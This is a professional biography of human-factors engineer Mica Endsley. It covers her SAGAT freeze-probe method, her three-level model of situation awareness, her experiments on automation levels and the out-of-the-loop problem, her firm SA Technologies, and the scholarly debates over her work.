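# Mica Endsley: A Professional Biography

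## Engineering education and the Northrop years, 1982–1990

Mica Endsley is an American industrial engineer who studies how people keep track of fast-changing situations while operating complicated machines. She developed the most widely used account of situation awareness, founded the engineering firm SA Technologies, and led the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the US-based professional society of her field. From 2013 to 2015 she was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force.

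Endsley's field is human factors, also called ergonomics, the engineering discipline that fits machines, displays and procedures to what people can perceive, remember and decide. She defines situation awareness (SA) as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what they will do next. A driver merging onto a highway has to see the truck in the near lane, realize that it is closing, and judge whether the gap will still be there in four seconds. These three parts became the levels of the model she published in 1995. Researchers have proposed many other models, but the paper *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) used her definition as the starting point for a common definition for military testers.

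| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Engineer, rising to Engineering Specialist, Northrop Corporation |
| 1990–1995 | Assistant professor of industrial engineering, Texas Tech University |
| 1995–1997 | Associate professor of industrial engineering, Texas Tech University |
| 1996–1997 | Visiting associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics, Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| 1997–2013 | President, SA Technologies |
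| 2013–2015 | Chief Scientist, US Air Force |
| From 2015 | President, SA Technologies |
| From 2020 | Board member, Charles River Analytics |

Endsley earned a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering at Texas Tech in 1982, a master's at Purdue in 1985 and a doctorate in industrial and systems engineering at the University of Southern California (USC) in 1990. At Purdue she was a teaching assistant to James Barany, associate head of the School of Industrial Engineering. She organized lecture notes, wrote exams and lab materials and oversaw student projects. She said in Purdue University's alumni profile, *Mica R. Endsley*, that she learned more from this "than from all of my formal coursework put together." She also did research for the first time in the master's program. She liked being free to take courses across disciplines, which showed her how many issues come up when an organization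 designs and builds a new technology.

Her earliest listed papers fit that interest. In 1985 she gave two at the annual meeting of the Human Factors Society (now HFES), one on how individuals adjust to technological change and the other on how new technology affects people's commitment to their jobs. SA Technologies' publication list includes nothing on aircraft before 1987.

Endsley joined Northrop, a builder of military aircraft in the Los Angeles area, as an Engineer in 1985, the year she received her master's degree. She became Engineer II in 1986, Senior Engineer in 1987 and Engineering Specialist in 1989. She worked on aviation there while pursuing her doctorate, and wrote her first report on measuring situation awareness for Northrop in 1987, three years before USC awarded the degree.

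### Judging a cockpit

The Air Force was working hard on training and hardware to give combat pilots a better grasp of the battle around them. *Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991), a review by an Air Force major at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, reports that finding out whether any of it worked was harder than expected.

Kills and losses in a simulator, the obvious measure, depend on pilots' decisions and flying skill as well as their awareness of the battle, so a pilot who is fully aware can still lose. A design team that compares two displays on kills alone cannot tell whether the higher-scoring display improved pilots' awareness or was used by better pilots.

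Asking pilots afterwards also has a problem, because people fill gaps in memory with reasonable guesses. Fracker describes a 1988 experiment by Kibbe in which subjects watched a radar warning receiver, the instrument that alerts a pilot to hostile radars, and later estimated how often each type of threat had appeared. Subjects with no other task guessed too high, while those who also had a tracking task guessed too low. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness do not help much either, because a pilot who has missed an enemy aircraft does not know to lower the score.

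Cockpits were also about to get software that gave advice. Endsley's first aviation paper, presented to the Human Factors Society in 1987, was *The Application of Human Factors to the Development of Expert Systems for Advanced Cockpits*. Expert systems, a leading form of artificial intelligence at the time, are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Pilots using such a program still need situation awareness, because they have seconds to decide whether its advice fits the fight outside and must rely on their own understanding of the fight to do so.

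### The SAGAT procedure

Endsley's solution was to pause the simulated battle and question the pilots, a method she called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). She described it in the 1987 Northrop report and presented it at the National Aerospace and Electronics Conference in 1988. She later set out the rules for using it in her chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), the proceedings of a conference in Daytona Beach, Florida.

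1. The analyst works out what the pilot is trying to achieve on the mission and lists everything the pilot needs to know to achieve it, about the aircraft's own systems as well as the world outside. Each item becomes a question. Some ask for plain data, some for what the data mean and some for what will happen next.
2. The pilot practices. Three to five trial freezes are usually enough.
3. The pilot flies the mission and the computer halts it at a random moment, though never in the first three to five minutes, when the pilot is still building up a picture, and never within a minute of the last halt.
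4. The displays go blank. The pilot answers a random selection of the questions, guessing where unsure and conferring with nobody. After a set time, two minutes for example, the mission resumes whether or not the pilot has finished.
5. The computer has stored the true state of the simulation at the freeze. Where a question calls for judgment, such as which enemy matters most, an experienced observer with access to all the information supplies the correct answer.
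6. Each answer counts as right if it falls within a tolerance band around the true value. Being 10 miles per hour off the true groundspeed might be acceptable. A question the pilot was asked and left blank counts as wrong.

Endsley found that when freezes came at fixed times or with particular events, pilots learned when to expect them and could prepare, so the timing needs to be random. The questions need to cover a broad range because pilots asked only about enemy altitude would watch altitude more closely. A display might then appear better only because pilots had shifted their attention from the fuel gauge to altitude.

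Here is an invented example. A pilot faces four enemy fighters, and the simulation freezes seven minutes in.

| Question | Pilot's answer | Correct answer | Tolerance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of nearest enemy | 23,200 ft | 24,000 ft | 1,000 ft | Right |
| Number of enemy aircraft | 3 | 4 | None | Wrong |
| Own fuel | 5,000 lb | 5,100 lb | 300 lb | Right |
| Most dangerous enemy | Northern leader | Southern leader | None | Wrong |
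| Next enemy to come into missile range | Northern leader | Northern leader | None | Right |

A score of three out of five is not very informative. It is more useful to compare answers to each question across many freezes. Suppose pilots give the right altitude in 30 of 40 freezes with a new display and in 22 of 40 with the old one, or 75% against 55%. If the answers are treated as independent, a chi-square test gives about 3.5, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 60 freezes for each display, the same percentages give about 5.3, which is significant. Endsley's own guideline was 30 to 60 samples of each question for each design, which is why a SAGAT study takes so much simulator time.

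The method also requires repeating the analysis in step 1 for every kind of job, and it only works for jobs that a simulator can reproduce and a researcher can safely interrupt. Northrop had the simulators and a need for the method. Endsley used SAGAT there to compare avionics systems and display hardware, and she and her colleague Cheryl Bolstad tested single against dual range scales on a display. In 1989 she wrote a set of questions for advanced bombers.

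### The dissertation and the dispute over memory

Endsley's 1990 USC dissertation, *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making: Theory and Measurement*, was never published as a book, and the published citations do not name her supervisor. Its contents can be traced through her later publications. In 1994 she published two chapters under the same main title, subtitled "Theory" and "Measurement," and in 1995 two journal articles on the same subjects. According to her later summary in Garland and Endsley, the dissertation's measurement work showed that the SAGAT questions were relevant to what fighter pilots need to know, that freezing the simulation did not change how the pilots performed, and that they could go on answering for five or six minutes without their memory fading.

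That last result surprised people who knew the laboratory literature. Information in working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number while one dials it, is lost within seconds without rehearsal. Fracker, who had discussed the subject with Endsley and thanked her in his preface, reviewed two experiments she had reported in 1989, in which experienced fighter pilots flew simulated combat missions. In the first, she varied the length of the freeze and found virtually no increase in error after as much as six minutes. In the second, she varied the number of freezes from none to three, reasoning that pilots who had lost track of the situation would fly worse when the mission resumed, but kills and losses did not change.

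Endsley conceded that her measures might have been too coarse to detect the decay. She thought it more likely that the laboratory studies were a poor guide, because they tested memory for random letters and digits. Her pilots, by contrast, were experts remembering a battle that was meaningful to them, and they could draw on long-term memory.

Fracker accepted that this was plausible and based an objection on it. If pilots answer from long-term memory, some may be inferring the enemy's position from experience, even though they weren't aware of it when the screen went dark. SAGAT would then measure what pilots can reconstruct when they have time to think, rather than what they know during combat.

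This is a fair point about the absolute scores, which may well overstate the pilot's awareness. It matters less for comparing displays, which is what Northrop used the method for. The same pilots bring the same experience to both displays, so experience alone doesn't explain well why they would score reliably higher with one of them. Guessing from experience would mostly narrow the difference in scores between a good display and a bad one.

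Fracker also worried that the questions teach pilots what to look at. Asking about everything, as Endsley did, reduces the problem but does not fully remove it, since a pilot who has sat through several freezes knows everything that might be asked. Fracker proposed ending the mission after one freeze and never using that pilot again, but he admitted this was impractical when pilots were few and studies needed a lot of data.

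### Do the scores predict combat results?

In a 1990 paper to the Human Factors Society, *Predictive Utility of an Objective Measure of Situation Awareness*, Endsley reported that SAGAT scores were indicative of how pilots performed in a combat simulation. Her one-line summary of the study in Garland and Endsley gives neither the number of pilots nor the size of the effect, so it doesn't show how strong the link was.

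The strength of the link matters because Fracker had looked for the same link and mostly failed to find it. He thought his was the only study to have tried, overlooking Endsley's paper. His subjects, who were not pilots, played a combat-like computer task in which the screen froze and one aircraft vanished. They then had to say either where it had been or whether it was friendly, hostile or neutral. Errors about location correlated with the probability of a kill at 0.02, and accuracy about identity at 0.10, neither meaningfully different from zero. The only significant relation was between slower identity answers and fewer kills.

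But he acknowledged that his measures were shaky. When the same people repeated the test the next day, their scores correlated with their earlier ones at only 0.13 for location, 0.49 for identity and 0.48 for kill probability. Even if two things are perfectly related, the expected correlation between noisy measures of them is only the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. For location that is √(0.13 × 0.48), or about 0.25, so a result near zero is very weak evidence either way. For identity it is about 0.48, well above the 0.10 he found. The identity result is some evidence against the idea that freeze questions in general predict success. It is weaker evidence against SAGAT, in which trained pilots answer a much wider set of questions.

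By early 1990 Endsley was taking SAGAT beyond the fighter cockpit. That March, engineers and psychologists met in Santa Barbara, California, to discuss remote-controlled machines and virtual environments. Durlach, Sheridan and Ellis collected the summaries in *Human Machine Interfaces for Teleoperators and Virtual Environments*. Endsley, listed under Northrop, was the sole author of a one-page summary, *Objective Evaluation of Situation Awareness for Dynamic Decision Makers in Teleoperations*. She argued that situation awareness should matter especially to teleoperators, who control machines from a distance, because they are cut off from the situation they need to be aware of. For this work she offered SAGAT, a definition of situation awareness, and a model of decision making that included it. Later that year she left Northrop for a teaching post at Texas Tech.

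## Research and teaching at Texas Tech and MIT, 1990–1997

Endsley joined the industrial engineering faculty at Texas Tech as an assistant professor in 1990 and became an associate professor in 1995. She spent 1996–1997 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a visiting associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics. During these years she developed a general theory from a method of testing cockpits, and she began the automation experiments that she later drew on as an adviser to the Air Force.

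She also extended her research beyond fighter aircraft. In 1994 she and Mark Rodgers wrote a report for the Federal Aviation Administration on what en route air traffic controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, need to know to do their jobs.

### The three-level model

Endsley published *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* in *Human Factors* in 1995. She had defined situation awareness several years earlier, and the article added an account of how people acquire it and what hinders them. In *Situation Awareness*, a review of this article and its companion on measurement, Wickens (2008) credited her with integrating and consolidating the previous decade's research.

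An invented case from air traffic control shows the three levels. A controller is handling a dozen aircraft. She has to make sure that aircraft at 27,000 feet stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

- **Perception (Level 1).** She reads from the radar screen that one aircraft is flying east at 27,000 feet and 480 knots, 40 nautical miles short of a point where two airways cross. Another is flying north toward the same point at the same height, 36 miles away and at 420 knots.
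- **Comprehension (Level 2).** She puts these facts together and relates them to her job. The tracks cross and there is no vertical gap, so this pair needs her attention more than the other ten aircraft do.
- **Projection (Level 3).** The first aircraft will reach the crossing in five minutes and the second about nine seconds later. They will be less than five miles apart in a little over four and a half minutes unless she does something.

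A trainee might have to work this out, and would run into limits on attention and working memory, both of which Endsley built into the model. While talking to a third pilot, the trainee can miss a change of altitude elsewhere on the screen. The trainee also has to hold the positions and speeds in working memory while combining them and calculating ahead.

Experienced controllers get around much of this with long-term memory. They have mental models, or knowledge of how a kind of system behaves, such as how slowly a heavily loaded airliner climbs. They also recognize typical situations. Two aircraft converging at the same height, for example, are a familiar pattern with an expected outcome and often a standard remedy, so the controller may see the conflict at a glance, without arithmetic. Endsley had given the same explanation for her pilots' ability to answer questions minutes after a simulation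 froze.

Goals determine which mental model a person uses and what that person looks for. An air traffic controller trying to reduce delays looks at the same screen differently from one trying to keep two aircraft apart. But information can also change the goal, as when a flashing alert pulls the controller away from sequencing arrivals. Endsley thought people had to alternate between pursuing goals and reacting to new information, because they would miss surprises if they only did the first and never get ahead of events if they only did the second. Expectations speed up this process but can also mislead people. If every flight on a route turns left at a certain point, a controller may "see" a turn that the pilot has not made.

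Endsley distinguished awareness from decisions and performance. In her account, awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. An air traffic controller who has spotted a conflict between two aircraft may still send one down into the path of a third, or give a good instruction that the pilot mishears. If the controller misses the conflict, the aircraft may still stay apart because one of the pilots happens to ask for a climb. Endsley also distinguished awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, her term for the process of reaching that state.

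Lee, Cassano-Pinche and Vicente examined 30 years of papers in *Human Factors* and found that the article had been cited 50% more often than any other.

### Testing the freeze

If awareness is separate from performance, researchers need to measure it separately. Endsley defended her method for doing so in the companion article, *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Its two studies date from her doctoral work with fighter pilots, where she found that freezing the simulation harmed neither the pilots' memory of the situation nor their fighting afterwards.

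This left open whether pilots behave differently merely because they know a test might come. Endsley tested this in another experiment with six former military fighter pilots, who averaged 2,803 hours of military flying. Each flew alone against four computer-controlled enemies on a simulator with a realistic stick and throttle. In a third of the missions, she told them she would measure only performance. In the rest, she warned them that the simulation might stop, and half of those missions did stop once, for two minutes. Each pilot flew five missions under each of the three conditions, 90 in all.

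Pilots made almost the same number of kills in all three conditions (F = 0.15, p = 0.86). They died slightly more often when they expected a stop that did not happen, but the difference was not statistically significant (F = 1.53, p = 0.22). The pilots told her afterwards that they had ignored the warning about the stop.

The result is evidence only against large effects. With 30 missions per condition, this kind of analysis has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation and would often miss a smaller one. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as independent, although they came from only six people. Still, a designer comparing two displays uses the same freezes with both, so a small effect on how pilots fly would matter little unless it favored one display.

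Reliability had been the weak point in Fracker's experiments, where people's scores changed a good deal from day to day. In 1994, Endsley and her former Northrop colleague Cheryl Bolstad reported that SAGAT scores were highly reliable across two sets of trials, though the study had only four participants.

Other researchers were meanwhile adapting SAGAT. At the Halden reactor project in Norway, a team developed a version for nuclear control rooms with 105 questions, covering 35 plant measurements in the past, present and future. The team asked, for example, whether the level in a tank was rising, falling or steady, because operators follow trends more than exact values. In one study, the team ranked six people by competence beforehand, and the ranking matched their scores fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.81 in magnitude). This was early evidence from outside Endsley's own group that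 freeze questions measure something real.

### The out-of-the-loop experiment

In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit, killing everyone on board but one. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for takeoff, and the automatic warning they relied on failed to sound. Endsley used accidents like this to illustrate the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people monitoring an automated system are slow to notice its failure and take over.

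There were several plausible causes. People monitoring automation may get bored and stop looking, or trust the machine too much. The automation may deprive them of feedback they would get from doing the job by hand. Or they may look at everything and still understand less of it, because they are following decisions they didn't make.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, looked for the cause by automating a thinking task rather than a manual one. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with help from an expert system, at one of five levels of automation:

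1. The participant decided without help.
2. The system recommended an option and the participant decided.
3. The system chose, but needed the participant's consent to act.
4. The system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The system chose and acted alone.

When the expert system then failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those who had been using full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness than those who had worked manually throughout. Participants who had kept some control lost less situation awareness than those who had used full automation.

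The most informative result was that participants under full automation still knew the basic facts but understood less of what they meant. Boredom or misplaced trust should have made them miss the facts too, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who doesn't have to choose a route has no reason to work out why one is better than another. If they are right, more vigilant monitoring or better alarms won't solve the problem, and designers have to leave people some of the thinking.

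### Intermediate levels of automation

Endsley developed ten levels of automation with David Kaber, a graduate research assistant at Texas Tech who later joined Mississippi State University. They divided control of a system into four tasks, which were monitoring its state, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns these tasks differently to the person, the computer or both.

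| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
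| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In March 1997, Kaber and Endsley presented *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* to chemical engineers in Houston. The paper summarized an experiment on all ten levels of automation. Thirty students played a computer game in which colored boxes of different sizes drifted toward the center of the screen at different speeds. Players earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalized for those that got through. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so players needed a strategy.

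Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the game froze three times for SAGAT questions. Endsley and Kaber later reported the study in full in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

No level was best on every measure. Players dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3 (batch processing), where they planned and the computer helped carry out the plans. They let the fewest boxes through at levels 7 and 8. Whether the person or the computer made the final selection hardly affected performance. Players recovered worst from automation failure after working at levels 3 and 8. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to players queuing boxes in advance, which kept them thinking about future moves when the automation stopped.

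The awareness results do not fit the earlier theory well. Only comprehension differed between levels, and it was higher when the computer made or shared the selection, including under full automation. Endsley and Kiris had found the opposite. Level 8 combined good comprehension with poor recovery, although the navigation experiment had suggested that the two were linked. Kaber and Endsley attributed the comprehension results to workload, since players who had to plan, monitor and choose had less time to look at the boxes. That is plausible in a game with more boxes than anyone can handle, and it implies that the effect of automation on awareness depends on how busy people are without it. The students answered the awareness questions in different trials from those with failures, so the experiment could not test whether a student who understood the game well at a given moment would have recovered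 faster.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later study by other researchers, called the evidence for medium levels of automation "somewhat mixed" and noted that few studies had tested those levels systematically. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments and reached a conclusion closer to Endsley and Kiris's. More automation generally improved routine performance but made failures harder to handle, especially once the machine went from analyzing information to choosing actions.

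### Pilots and controllers

At MIT, Endsley worked with R. John Hansman, a professor of aeronautics, on shared awareness among people in different places. Pilots could see storms on their weather radar that controllers could not see well, while controllers had a picture of the surrounding traffic that pilots lacked. Airlines also wanted more freedom to choose their own routes, known as free flight, which would require more negotiation between pilots and controllers.

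With Hansman's student Todd Farley and others, they had pilots and controllers negotiate route changes in a simulation, with and without access to the same traffic and weather information. The work appeared from 1998 onward. Endsley's model implies that such negotiations require more than a common display. A pilot sees a storm as a rough ride, while a controller sees it as a stream of aircraft leaving their planned routes, so each can read the display correctly and still be surprised by what the other wants. In her account, team members need to agree on the information that both their jobs require, but not to know everything the others know.

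### Objections to the concept

Nadine Sarter and David Woods called situation awareness "critical but ill-defined" in the title of a 1991 article. They thought researchers were using the term for too many things and neglecting the role of time, even though people build up awareness through repeated assessments. Endsley addressed much of this criticism in her 1995 model by specifying the parts of situation awareness and how they fit together, but the model did not produce agreement. In the same year, Smith and Hancock defined situation awareness as a kind of consciousness directed at the outside world, which is hard to reconcile with a state of knowledge that an experimenter can score.

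John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept of situation awareness could become circular. An investigator might say that a pilot responded wrongly because he had lost situation awareness, then cite the wrong response as evidence of the loss. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that situation awareness was a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. In their view, it replaced one label with another instead of breaking the phenomenon into parts, it applied to almost anything, and no observation could prove it wrong.

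SA Technologies lists three 2015 articles by Endsley on the dispute. In the main one, *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings*, she argued that critics had misread her model by taking its three levels for a fixed sequence, in which a person collects all the data, then interprets them and then predicts. She replied that the levels are ascending but not linear. A controller, for example, can predict a conflict from partial data and use the prediction to decide where to look next. She also rejected claims that the model was driven only by incoming data, that it was static and that it kept all awareness in working memory.

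She was largely right on these points. Goals, expectations and long-term memory are central to the 1995 article, and describing it as only a three-step pipeline leaves out most of its content.

Besides the misreading, Endsley disagreed with Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues about what can be aware. They held that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment, with no single member holding all of it. Endsley objected that a display contains information but is not aware of anything. Much of the disagreement is over how to use the word, but it also has a practical effect, since an analyst who follows Stanton will map how information moves between people and instruments, while one who follows Endsley will question the people.

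The charge of circularity is easier to answer in the laboratory than after an accident. SAGAT scores do not depend on how the mission ends, so a pilot can score well and still lose. Specific predictions can also fail, as the one about automation and comprehension did in Kaber's experiment. Without such scores, an accident investigator must often infer what the crew knew from what they did, which is the circularity Flach described. Dekker took up this problem in 2015 in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, warning that the phrase lets investigators blame operators for not knowing what became obvious only in hindsight. Endsley replied in the same journal that the concept was "operationally necessary and scientifically grounded."

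She then tried to settle the scientific part of the dispute with a meta-analysis of 243 studies, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. She compared SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Technique (SPAM), in which people answer questions while the task continues, and found that the two predicted performance equally well. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues objected in 2020 that her average correlation between awareness and performance included only statistically significant results. Endsley had justified this on the grounds that "not all measures of SA are relevant to performance."

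Leaving out results that aren't statistically significant guarantees a high average correlation. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so every study of that size that passes the filter shows at least a moderate link, even if the true link is weak. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that the filter had removed half of the reported results and inflated the average by 56%. The filter also revived the complaint about falsifiability, because a measure that failed to predict performance was excluded as irrelevant instead of counting against the theory.

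When all the results are included, the link between situation awareness and performance remains positive, at about two-thirds of the size Endsley reported. This is consistent with her 1995 claim that awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. The link is much too weak for an investigator to conclude from a bad outcome that the operator had lost situation awareness.

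## SA Technologies, professional leadership and honors

In 1997, Endsley left MIT and academia to found SA Technologies, a firm specializing in cognitive engineering, the part of human factors concerned with designing systems around how operators think and decide. She was president until 2013, when she left for the Air Force, and has been president again since 2015.

From January 1996 to January 1997, Endsley and William M. Jones carried out a study for the Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory under a larger contractor, Logicon Technical Services. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley & Jones, 1997) lists their organization as Endsley Consulting of Marietta, Georgia. *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays* (Bolstad & Endsley, 1998) gives the same Marietta address for SA Technologies, so the firm probably grew out of the consultancy.

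The 1997 study was about "information dominance," the military aim of collecting and using information while preventing the enemy from doing the same. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition produced a new plan for its air operations every 72 hours, a process that typically took weeks. But its command center had equipment to handle more than 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day. Endsley and Jones argued that having more data than the enemy would not be enough, because each unit needs different information and has to understand it in time to act. They recommended working out what each team needs to know, helping teams develop a common understanding of the job, and giving them shared displays.

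Routledge's *Mica Endsley*, an author page from when SA Technologies was based in Marietta, describes the firm's business as the analysis, design, measurement and training of situation awareness in fields such as aviation, health care, power systems and military operations. Bolstad, who had worked with Endsley at Northrop, joined her at the firm, as did Debra Jones, who has a doctorate from Texas Tech and became vice president of operations. According to Purdue University, the firm has been in Mesa, Arizona, since Endsley's return in 2015.

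### From operators' goals to a display

Much of the firm's design work starts with goal-directed task analysis, a way of interviewing operators to find out what they need to know.

1. An analyst interviews experienced operators and asks what they are trying to achieve.
2. The analyst splits each goal into smaller ones and lists the decisions that each requires.
3. For every decision, the operators explain what they would ideally want to know, whether or not their present equipment shows it. The analyst sorts the answers into things to perceive, understand and predict.
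4. Other operators check the list and correct it.
5. Designers use the list to choose what a display should show and what belongs together on it. They then test the design with operators, often in a simulator.

The interviews are about goals because people who describe their tasks mostly describe their current equipment. A controller who writes flight details on paper strips will mention the strips, which is of little use to an engineer who wants to replace them. The controller needs to know which aircraft will arrive first whatever the equipment.

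The research with MIT on how pilots and controllers negotiate route changes also moved from identifying goals to running a test. Endsley, Farley, Hansman and others published a list of airline pilots' information needs in 1998. In *The Effects of Shared Information on Pilot-Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation*, Farley, Hansman and colleagues (1999) compared pilots' goals and needs with those of controllers to find where their interests coincided or competed.

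A simplified, invented example shows what such a comparison looks like when a storm lies across a flight's route.

| | Pilot | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A safe and smooth flight | Safe spacing between all aircraft |
| Decision | Should I ask for a detour? | Can I approve it? |
| Perceive | Position and strength of the storm, fuel on board | Position, height and heading of nearby aircraft |
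| Understand | Whether the route crosses the worst of the storm | Whether the detour crosses another aircraft's path |
| Predict | Where the storm will be in 20 minutes, fuel left on arrival | How many other flights will want the same detour |

A pilot who can also see the nearby traffic can ask for a detour the controller can approve, and a controller who can see the storm can offer one before the pilot asks. But the controller usually doesn't need to know exactly how much fuel the plane has.

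Pilots who can see the traffic might argue about it with busy controllers, so the researchers used their simulation to test whether shared information made the two groups cooperate or compete. In his MIT thesis, *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information*, Farley (1999) reported that both groups had better situation awareness with shared information and were willing to cooperate. Controllers also kept aircraft apart more reliably when their radar displays showed a good picture of the weather. Farley thought the weather display was a simple, low-risk addition that should come into service sooner.

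This exploratory experiment reproduced only part of each job, so it supports developing the display more than relying on it. It also tested the shared information rather than the analysis behind it. Designers might have thought of showing controllers the weather without interviewing anyone about goals.

Bolstad and Endsley came closer to testing the analysis in their research on shared displays, also published as conference papers in 1999 and 2000. Some teams used shared displays tailored to what each member needed to know, while others used displays that repeated everything on a teammate's screen. The tailored displays improved team performance, but the full copies worsened it by overloading people with information they didn't need. The results counted against the popular military idea of giving everyone the same picture, and gave the firm's clients a reason to pay for the interviews.

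### Training and measurement

SA Technologies also designed training. Its publication list by subject, *Leading Situation Awareness Research*, includes computer-based training for private pilots, PC-based tools for infantry soldiers and a program for aircraft maintenance teams. Situation awareness applies to maintenance too, though less obviously than to combat flying. A mechanic who takes over a half-finished repair at a shift change has to know what the last shift did, what it means for the aircraft and what could go wrong next.

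Some of the firm's later research put the interview results into software. In 2011 its researchers modeled the situation awareness of Army platoon leaders with fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of concepts joined by weighted links. For example, a report of enemy movement might strongly raise the estimated threat to a platoon's flank, which might slightly strengthen the case for moving. A computer can use the map to estimate what a set of reports means for a leader's goals, but the quality of the estimate depends on the weights that experts supply.

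Endsley also continued to work on measuring situation awareness. In a 2020 meta-analysis, she found that people's ratings of their own awareness diverge from objective measures, which supports the case she made for SAGAT in the 1980s. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Situation Awareness Measurement* (2021) is her guide to measuring it in individuals and teams.

Outside the firm, the quality of situation awareness measurement still varies. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, better situation awareness is a common requirement for military systems, but testers have no standard way of measuring it and sometimes measure it badly. This is probably partly because SAGAT requires freezing the task, and a testing team can't freeze a real aircraft in flight.

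Brain measurements might eventually avoid the need to stop the task. In 2024 Endsley and colleagues reported that people's situation awareness while watching for hazards in a driving task was associated with signals from EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, and fNIRS, which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. They published a further study in 2025 on whether these signals are valid measures during a complex task. Such signals could help show when an operator's awareness is low, but unlike SAGAT's questions, they would not reveal which aircraft the operator had missed.

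### The books

Endsley and Daniel Garland edited *Situation Awareness Analysis and Measurement* (2000), a collection for researchers that includes her review of situation awareness theory. Their volume of conference proceedings on the same subject had appeared five years earlier.

*Designing for Situation Awareness* is for people who build systems. Endsley wrote the first edition in 2003 with Betty Bolté and Debra Jones, and the second in 2012 with Jones alone. Part of the book is a catalog of "SA demons," common ways that designs and working conditions damage awareness. One is attentional tunneling, in which a person fixes on one thing and stops looking at the rest. Another is misplaced salience, in which the brightest color or loudest alarm belongs to something unimportant. A third is the out-of-the-loop problem from her automation experiments.

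The design principles are meant to prevent these problems. One is to organize information around goals rather than the sensors that supply it. Another is to show directly what the data mean. A pilot who reads that 5,000 pounds of fuel remain still has to work out whether that is enough, so a better display would also show how much fuel the aircraft will have left on landing. CRC Press, the publisher, counts 50 principles in the second edition, which added chapters on training and unmanned vehicles.

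The third edition of *Designing for Situation Awareness* (Endsley and Jones, 2025) is 562 pages long. It has chapters on driving, health care, command and control, and augmented reality, and it covers AI together with automation. By then Jones had left SA Technologies and was managing human engineering at Boeing's defense division. The two had reviewed their design method in a 2024 journal article. Because they developed the method themselves, comparisons by outsiders would be more persuasive evidence that it works better than other careful ways of designing a display.

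### Offices in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society

Endsley helped set up the society's Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making Technical Group, a section for members who study how people think and make decisions at work. Purdue University credits her with founding it, while other biographies call her a co-founder. "Co-founder" is probably more accurate, since a group like this needs several committed members to get started.

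She was also the founding editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, whose first volume appeared in 2007. The journal later became one of the main places where researchers debated her theory. A 2015 issue contained her long reply to critics of the three-level model and her "final reflections" on the debate. The society has given an annual prize for the journal's best article since 2013. Hansman shared it in 2016 and Kaber won it in 2019.

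Endsley served on the society's Executive Council and later as its president. She gave the presidential address, *Building Bridges to the Future of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, at the 2012 annual meeting in Boston. Routledge describes her as the immediate past president at a time when she still ran the firm in Marietta, so her term had ended before she left for the Air Force in 2013.

### Awards and professional credentials

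The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society made Endsley a Fellow, its senior grade of membership, and has given her three individual awards. As the reason for each award, the table below lists the general purpose published by the society. The Texas Tech entry also lists the award's general purpose, taken from Texas Tech University's *48th Annual Distinguished Engineer Awards Luncheon* (2014). Purdue wrote an individual citation for its 2023 award.

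| Year | Award | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Jack A. Kraft Innovator Award | HFES | Extending human factors to new areas |
| 2010 | Distinguished Engineer Award | Texas Tech University | Contributions to society and a career that brings credit to the college and to engineering |
| 2019 | Oliver Keith Hansen Outreach Award | HFES | Outreach to the public, government agencies and professional organizations |
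| 2020 | Arnold M. Small President's Distinguished Service Award | HFES | Career-long contributions that bring honor to the profession and the society |
| 2023 | Alumni award | Purdue University | "Revolutionary work in the field of human situation awareness" |

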